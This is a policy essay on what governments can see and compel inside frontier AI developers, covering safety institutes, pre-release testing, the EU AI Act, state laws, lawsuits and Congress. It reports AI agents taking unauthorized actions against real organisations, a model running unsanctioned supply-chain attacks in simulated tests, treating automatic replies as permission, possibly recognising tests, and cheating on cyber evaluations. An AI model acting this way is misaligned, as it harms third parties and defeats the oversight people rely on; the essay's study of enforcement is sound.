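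Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish regular reports and announce some events promptly. It must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. A costly hack would probably be material, but a model concealing its objectives during an internal test might not be, even if that was a much more serious warning.

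Shareholders also have the same reason as the company to undervalue precautions. They can lose only what they invested, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them no more on those shares than an ordinary bankruptcy. Pension and index funds have more reason to want caution, because they own shares in thousands of other companies that a disaster would damage. But they would have as much difficulty replacing Anthropic's directors as other outside shareholders would.

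## What can governments see inside an AI company?

A government enforcing a limit on superintelligence would need to know much more than a listed company has to tell its shareholders. It would also need to know early, because the dangerous step might be training a model, or using one for the company's own research without ever selling it.

### What a monitor would look for

Five kinds of information would help a public monitor notice such a step.

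| What to look for | Visible from outside | Visible only with access |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The data centre, its power supply and a rough idea of how many chips it holds | What the chips are computing |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Which models staff use, for what, and with what permissions |
| Share of research done by AI | Whatever figures the company publishes | Records of who, or what, planned and ran the experiments |
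| Security | Break-ins that become public | How well the company protects its models from thieves and its own staff |
| Incidents | Those whose victims notice and complain | Internal alerts and near misses |

Outsiders know least about how AI companies use new models internally and how much of the companies' research AI does, which are probably the best signs of recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's production code, the public could not check the figure.

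Even an inspector with full access would struggle to interpret such a figure, because a model that writes code under close direction contributes much less than one that decides which experiments to run. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a partial substitute by tracking how well models perform simplified AI research tasks. These results show what a model can do in a test, but not how much of a company's research it is already doing.

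### Three public bodies

Three public bodies do most of this work: AISI, the European Union's AI Office, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, the Trump administration had renamed CAISI to CAISSI to add "Super Intelligence" to its name.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
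| **Staff** | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About 36 to 40 in the AI safety unit |
| **Yearly budget** | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | £60 million (about $80 million) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| **Access to models** | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | By legal right, but the Act generally exempts testing before release |

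Only the AI Office has a legal right to information. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, and companies that refuse can be fined (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the exemption for testing before release leaves a large gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that this exemption made it unclear how the law applied to the break-in at Hugging Face.

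The AI Office is also very small for its job. Its enforcement team has 36 people, and eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand it to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that until the team grows, it will mostly act on complaints rather than check companies systematically.

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to monitor risks, but chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that the government elected in 2024 had promised to fill this gap but had not yet done so. AISI remains a research organisation inside a ministry.

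CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the department removed a description of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation. It also found that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration took the model offline, but the results had little influence on the decision.

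CAISI's official remit also leaves out much of what a monitor of superintelligence would look for. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but does not mention loss of control or automated AI research. CAISI is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which could conflict with its job of examining them.

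### Money, pay and skill

CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth the size of that of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer says AISI's budget is almost six times the size of CAISI's, because it counts a loan that brings CAISI's funds to about $15 million this year. DSIT (2025), the ministry that runs AISI, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30.

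Developers have far more money than CAISI. OpenAI may have spent as much on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident as CAISI receives in a year. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at roughly $68 billion a year, or more than CAISI's annual budget every hour and a half.

Public bodies can't match the developers' pay either. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours a larger CAISI, bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It thinks senior researchers would need more. Most AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a job advertisement reproduced by Jobs Radar. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much.

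Both institutes have nevertheless hired very good people. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. AISI has leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI, the British institute, seems to get more out of its talent. Transformer reports that the documentation OpenAI and Anthropic published for their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

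In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Budd raised reports of an order for CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but the public learned less about American models.

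In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money and attention.

### A pre-release evaluation, step by step

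AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how a public body examines a model and how hard the results can be to interpret.

AISI first had to get the model from OpenAI, which provided it before the public release and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity. This let AISI see what the model itself would attempt, rather than test only the product that customers get.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the evaluators then chose to test whether Astra, when told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, would attack outside systems, as other agents had over the summer. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets by compromising software they rely on.

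Next they needed a safe place to run the test, which AISI had recently failed to provide for another evaluation. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. For Astra, AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing the model did could affect the real world.

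In UK AISI's simulations, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI then told Astra more plainly, in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, that anything not listed was off limits. Attacks in those scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

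Interpreting these numbers takes judgment. Astra often sent requests for permission, and the simulation always replied automatically that it should use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval. It may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. A simulation is safer than a test on real systems but may therefore be a less reliable guide to how the model will behave on them. Evaluators also have to read long records of the model's actions to check that it solved a task honestly, and AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

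Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 95% chance that it won't happen in 50 runs. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A public body with more staff and computing power can therefore notice dangers that a smaller one would miss.

Finally, the evaluator reports its findings and the developer decides what to do. AISI published its 32-page report on 28 September, more than two weeks after Astra went on sale. AISI had no power to delay the release, but OpenAI kept cooperating. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI's newer model, again with its cyber safeguards disabled.

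### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Pre-release testing in the United States comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials develop a secret benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom it may choose together with the government.

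The whole procedure is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence, though Congress could still create one. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Thirty days is a tight limit for a government team, which would be starting with an unfamiliar model. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, although it had built the model and had unlimited access to it.

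The order would also miss much of what matters for superintelligence. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days are tied to a planned release, so a company could use a model internally for months without the government having any right to see it.

### A mandatory test that expires

The same week as the order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make testing compulsory. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

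Khan argues that such a test constrains a developer only if CAISI has the capacity to run it. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each able to complete one evaluation before the deadline, and five developers submit models at once. Two of the models go on sale untested. Each model therefore has a 60% chance of being tested, and if an evaluation catches 70% of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 42% chance of being caught. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could further reduce its chance of being tested by submitting its model when CAISI was busiest.

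Even if CAISI caught the model, the developer could still release it. The developer would face bad publicity and possibly lawsuits if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo them. She suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

Khan acknowledges that OpenAI's design has an advantage in that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, and a slow agency could not hold up a harmless product indefinitely. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to build its capacity before the tests became compulsory. But an agency that can keep up when the law takes effect may fall behind two years later, when developers are releasing more models and each is harder to test.

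Khan also worries that developers could influence what counts as dangerous, even if CAISI wrote the final text. CAISI would develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with them, using data they supplied. The blueprint relies on private assessors for regular checks of internal models and security, but few qualified assessors exist. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government employees might do this work sooner and more independently.

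OpenAI wanted the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, developers might for a time face neither state laws nor federal tests for those risks.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A government can learn about some dangers without testing anything, by requiring companies to report their accidents. OpenAI's blueprint and *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft by Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would both require developers to disclose more. Khan finds that such proposals agree most on incident reporting.

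It is difficult to decide what must be reported. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. People could argue even longer over "dangerous model behavior", a phrase in OpenAI's blueprint. Regulators will receive too many trivial reports if the definition is too broad and miss the warnings if it is too narrow. Khan adds that the law would need to set a deadline, specify who receives the reports and keep sensitive details confidential.

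OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving deployed models. That wording could exclude an accident with a model still in the laboratory, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The requirement would also reveal little about open-weight models, because their developers cannot observe what happens on other people's computers.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI traced its agents to Hugging Face only after the victim had made the intrusion public. If the reporting deadline started when the developer discovered the incident, the government would have learned of the intrusion from the news before OpenAI had to report it. Regulators could partly solve this by also taking reports from victims and business customers. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

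Whistleblowers can reveal what a company's managers don't know or would prefer to hide. The OpenAI team that noticed warning signs in May could also have taken its concerns to a regulator if it had had a protected channel. The AI Office now has such a channel, and California law protects some AI whistleblowers. The Trahan and Obernolte draft would add federal protection against retaliation.

Whistleblower protection is relatively easy to write, because Congress can copy it from existing laws on financial fraud. But OpenAI's blueprint, which would protect employees who report "severe risks", doesn't define the term, and Khan points out that a fired employee would need a clear definition to win in court. Whistleblowers are cheap for the government, since it does not have to pay them or place inspectors in every laboratory. However, the government does need people who can tell whether a tip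 about a strange training run is serious.

### Can governments keep up?

There is good evidence for pessimism about how much governments can see. According to Uuk, the New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found the gap between AI and policymaking to be one of the widest ever for a technology. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, while its budget is due to stay flat for years. Even *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, concludes that the government lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to see what was coming.

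But most of these weaknesses result from funding choices. IFP estimates that CAISI could do everything the administration has asked of it for $84 million a year. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million for CAISI. A House funding rule limited another bill to $20 million, according to Transformer, and the Trahan and Obernolte draft, which would authorize $100 million, has stalled. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does.

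A monitor also doesn't need to spend as much as a developer. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so Khan expects the main costs to be scarce experts and secure facilities. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at public-sector pay, and it finds flaws that the developers missed. Rules that allow faster hiring would help CAISI do the same, though they would not close the pay gap with AI companies. An agency that recruits from these companies would need rules for staff who later return to them, since an examiner hoping for a job at OpenAI might test its models less strictly.

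The British record is therefore good evidence that, with enough funding, a government can develop the ability to test models it receives. Funding helps less with models that a developer keeps to itself. AISI has tested the monitoring systems that companies use internally, which is more access than most outsiders get, but it did so with the companies' consent. To find out which unreleased models a company was using, and how much of its research they did, a government would need a legal right to inspect the company's records. Congress was not close to creating such a right in 2026. Bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would write CAISI's testing agreements into law but keep them voluntary.

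## What can governments compel, and have they done it?

A government has legal powers over a developer that nobody else has, even if it sees little of the developer's work. This is the main reason to think that only governments can enforce a limit.

### The argument that only governments can enforce

The argument has four steps:

1. A limit is binding only if someone can impose it on a developer that never agreed to it, or that agreed and has changed its mind.
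2. Imposing it means taking the developer's money, seizing its equipment, closing its buildings or imprisoning its managers, or credibly threatening to.
3. Only a state may lawfully do these things. A trade association that locked a member out of its own data centre would be committing a crime.
4. A binding limit therefore needs a state behind it.

Private bodies can only withdraw something a company wants, such as membership or insurance. Even a contract between two developers to slow down would need a court to enforce it.

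The second step is the easiest to challenge. Frontier developers need advanced chips, which very few companies can supply. By refusing to sell to a reckless developer, those suppliers could hold it back without its consent or a state's help. But they would lose one of their best customers, and a joint refusal could break antitrust law.

Under this argument, a state has to back the limit, but someone else could write it and check that developers comply. The argument concerns what states can do and gives no reason to expect that they will do it.

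### Power, authority and use

In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them without authorization from Congress, and the owners got their mills back. An administration that sent marshals to shut down a training run might lose in court for the same reason.

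A statute does not deter anyone either if companies expect the government to leave it unused.

In 2023, an order from the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order gave officials no power to stop a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The laws on frontier developers

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? |
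|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Yes |
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No | No |
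| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | No |
| **China, generative AI measures** | Services for the mainland public that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | No | Yes |

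The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Developers must address serious risks, including loss of control (1848, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission should learn of the model before it goes on sale. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

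California's law is much weaker but covers more of what happens inside the laboratory. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around human oversight, and must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically.

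New York's legislature went further and passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach and adds independent audits, which should make it harder for a company to hide that it has ignored its own framework.

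China's rules work most like a licence, because a company has to file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. But the assessment required for filing mostly covers content. The national standard for it lists 31 risks, many of them political or commercial, and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A model that could automate AI research might pass easily. The rules also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public.

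None of these laws lets an official stop a training run. The two strongest apply mainly to what a company sells, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research, and neither regulator would have a clear right to intervene.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers the topics in the law and to follow it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it does so. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty. The state can therefore enforce the safeguards a company chose without having to decide which safeguards are best.

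In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied, as Fortune reported, that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because companies write the rules that SB 53 holds them to, they can reduce their legal risk by keeping those rules vague.

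A company can also divide its promises between documents. OpenAI put what California and the EU require into its Frontier Governance Framework and kept its Preparedness Framework as a fuller document, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A prosecutor could argue that the fuller document also counts as a framework under the law. If a court disagreed, OpenAI's most ambitious promises would remain voluntary.

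SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The law did not prevent the withdrawal, though there is no sign that it was the reason for it.

The EU uses a code of practice to make companies' promises more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses must find another. Signatories must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, which can question whether it is adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that developers still have a lot of discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. Even so, a regulator that can reject a weak framework has an important advantage over one that can only enforce what the developer wrote.

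### Are the penalties large enough?

As a rough test, a fine deters a breach if the probability of punishment times the fine exceeds the developer's gain (Becker's condition, q × F > G). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum EU fine of 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. If the chance that the Commission detects and punishes the breach is 30%, the expected fine is €450 million. A breach worth €1 billion would then be profitable on average, and one worth €2 billion would be profitable even if the maximum fine were certain.

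The maximum is even lower for a fast-growing company because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer's turnover had been €20 billion that year, the maximum would be only €600 million.

Losing access to the market would cost the developer far more than a fine. Suppose it earns €5 billion a year in profit from European customers. If the Commission fined it €1.5 billion and kept its models off the market for a year, it would lose €6.5 billion. With the same 30% chance of punishment, its expected loss would be €1.95 billion, more than four times the expected fine alone.

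The Commission may hesitate to go that far, because European companies would lose tools they depend on. A developer could also keep selling an older model while the Commission restricted its newest one. And a developer that expected to reach superintelligence within a year might be willing to give up its European profits until then.

The American penalties are tiny by comparison. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the chance of punishment is 30%, that penalty deters only breaches worth less than $300,000 to the company. A prosecutor could allege many violations at once, but even 100 of them would cost Anthropic about half a day's revenue. The bad publicity would probably hurt more, and people suing the company could use the state's findings as evidence.

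None of the three Western laws in the table allows executives to be imprisoned for breaking its safety rules, whereas American antitrust law allows prison sentences for some agreements between rivals.

### The first European cases

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the European Commission sent its first requests for information in August but did not name the recipients. It also reported that the Commission did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

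The AI Office later sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had voluntarily provided about their agents' break-ins insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. It asked about security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a serious risk, which can lead to an evaluation of the model.

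On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not yet opened a formal case against either company. A spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

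A fine would take longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure that has applied since 10 August. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company may see the file and reply in writing before the Commission decides. The company could then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These steps protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but a developer could release several new models before the process ends.

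The bigger problem is that the Act may not cover the incidents at all, since they happened during tests and it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as a question of whether the Act covers rogue models that escape the testing environment.

The Commission can reasonably reply that a developer with advanced models on the market has a continuing duty to assess and reduce their risks. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do this during internal research. That argument is strongest for a model already on sale, or closely related to one, and much weaker for the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

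The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a company does on purpose to gather data. OpenAI was not using Hugging Face to gather data, so this exception probably does not apply, even though an escaped agent operates in the real world.

The dispute matters more than the size of any fine. If the companies' reading prevails, European officials will have little say over a developer that keeps its most dangerous work in-house, whereas under the Commission's reading the law would cover at least some of that work without amendment.

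### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

Florida has asked a court for something closer to a halt. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law and several other legal theories. He had earlier opened an investigation that grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The lawsuit went to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

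On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The wording quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) would require a third party to approve the guardrails. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need something like a licence to train its next model, although no legislature has created such a licence.

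In his motion, Uthmeier used OpenAI's own statements against it. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face, the attempted hacks of federal websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. He also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed an order of this kind, writing that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic and Google could carry on if the court stopped only OpenAI, and the frontier would keep advancing.

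The motion also stretches consumer protection law, which suits Florida's complaints about how OpenAI markets ChatGPT and collects children's data. It is harder to see how training a model deceives consumers in Florida before anyone there has used it. A court would normally also want evidence that the state is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A state judge may be reluctant to control research nationwide on that basis.

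The size of the possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If each of a million users counted as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion, but if each misleading advertisement did, the total might be too small to affect OpenAI much. The motion has not stopped the company's work so far, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

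### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has used its existing powers to demand information from AI companies. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

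These demands are compulsory, unlike the testing agreements that developers sign with CAISI. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to order it to comply. The agency can therefore learn about past incidents even though Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI. It may also be able to act on a broken safety promise, even one made outside a legally required framework, because misleading customers about a product's safety can be a deceptive practice.

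Punishment is slower because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking it. An order against an AI developer could require outside audits or better containment, and Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. But if a case took as long as Facebook's, the company would not be penalized until around 2033.

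### What Congress would have to pass

Several senators have proposed giving the federal government stronger powers over AI. Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Secure AI Development Act, as Senator Warner's office (2026) described it in July, would require the most advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before deployment. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed making developers install an emergency shut-off. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

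Of these proposals, only a ban like the one Sanders wants would directly forbid building superintelligence. Mandatory testing before deployment would miss a model kept inside the laboratory. A shut-off could stop such a model, but only if somebody noticed the danger and had the authority to order the shutdown. OpenAI can already halt its own research jobs, so a legal duty to install a switch would change less than a legal power to order the company to use it.

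None of this had become law by early December. In September, the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up consideration of his bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). Talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate can pass a bill without the usual debate if nobody objects. One senator can prevent this, so Warner's setback does not show that most senators opposed his bill. Supporters of mandatory limits need either unanimous agreement or enough votes and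 floor time to overcome the opponents.

### Asking instead of ordering

Without a statute, American officials have mostly made requests of AI companies. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told staff that the company planned a limited rollout.

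Such requests carry weight because the government is a large customer and can cause trouble for a company in other ways. The administration's removal of an Anthropic model earlier in the year gave companies another reason to take officials seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from training its next model.

A request in December came much closer to a limit on research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep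 their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The companies may have been right that these measures were enough, and a pause would also have delayed work on repairing the weaknesses. But they made that judgment themselves, even though the agency has more expertise on the matter than almost anyone. The agency could only ask for a pause, whereas a statute could have let it order one and let the companies ask a judge to review the order.

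The agency has also depended on the companies' goodwill for access. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the agency's red teams, which test systems by attacking them, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model because their authority to use it came through a programme that Anthropic had set up.

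## When do governments fail as enforcers?

A government with the legal power to order a pause could still be a bad enforcer. It might want the race to continue, or let developers shape its rules. It might change course after an election or act too late. It might even use its power over developers to make them less careful.

### Governments that want to win

In September 2026, Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summing up the American argument against a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). President Trump agrees. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" after Amodei called for a slower pace. Trump dismissed the developers' warnings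 as a hoax, and he expects lightly regulated AI to boost the economy. A pause that sent share prices down would also hurt any president politically.

The armed forces also want speed. In January, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) adopted a strategy that treats military AI as a race (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed some testing and certification rules as "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. A department with these priorities is unlikely to welcome another agency's order to delay a model.

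Bessent's argument is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a short delay for testing. Suppose the American lead is six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and officials spend 30 days testing each finished model while its developer trains the next one. Every release comes 30 days late, so the lead in released models shrinks only once, to about five months. A halt on training would use up the whole lead in six months.

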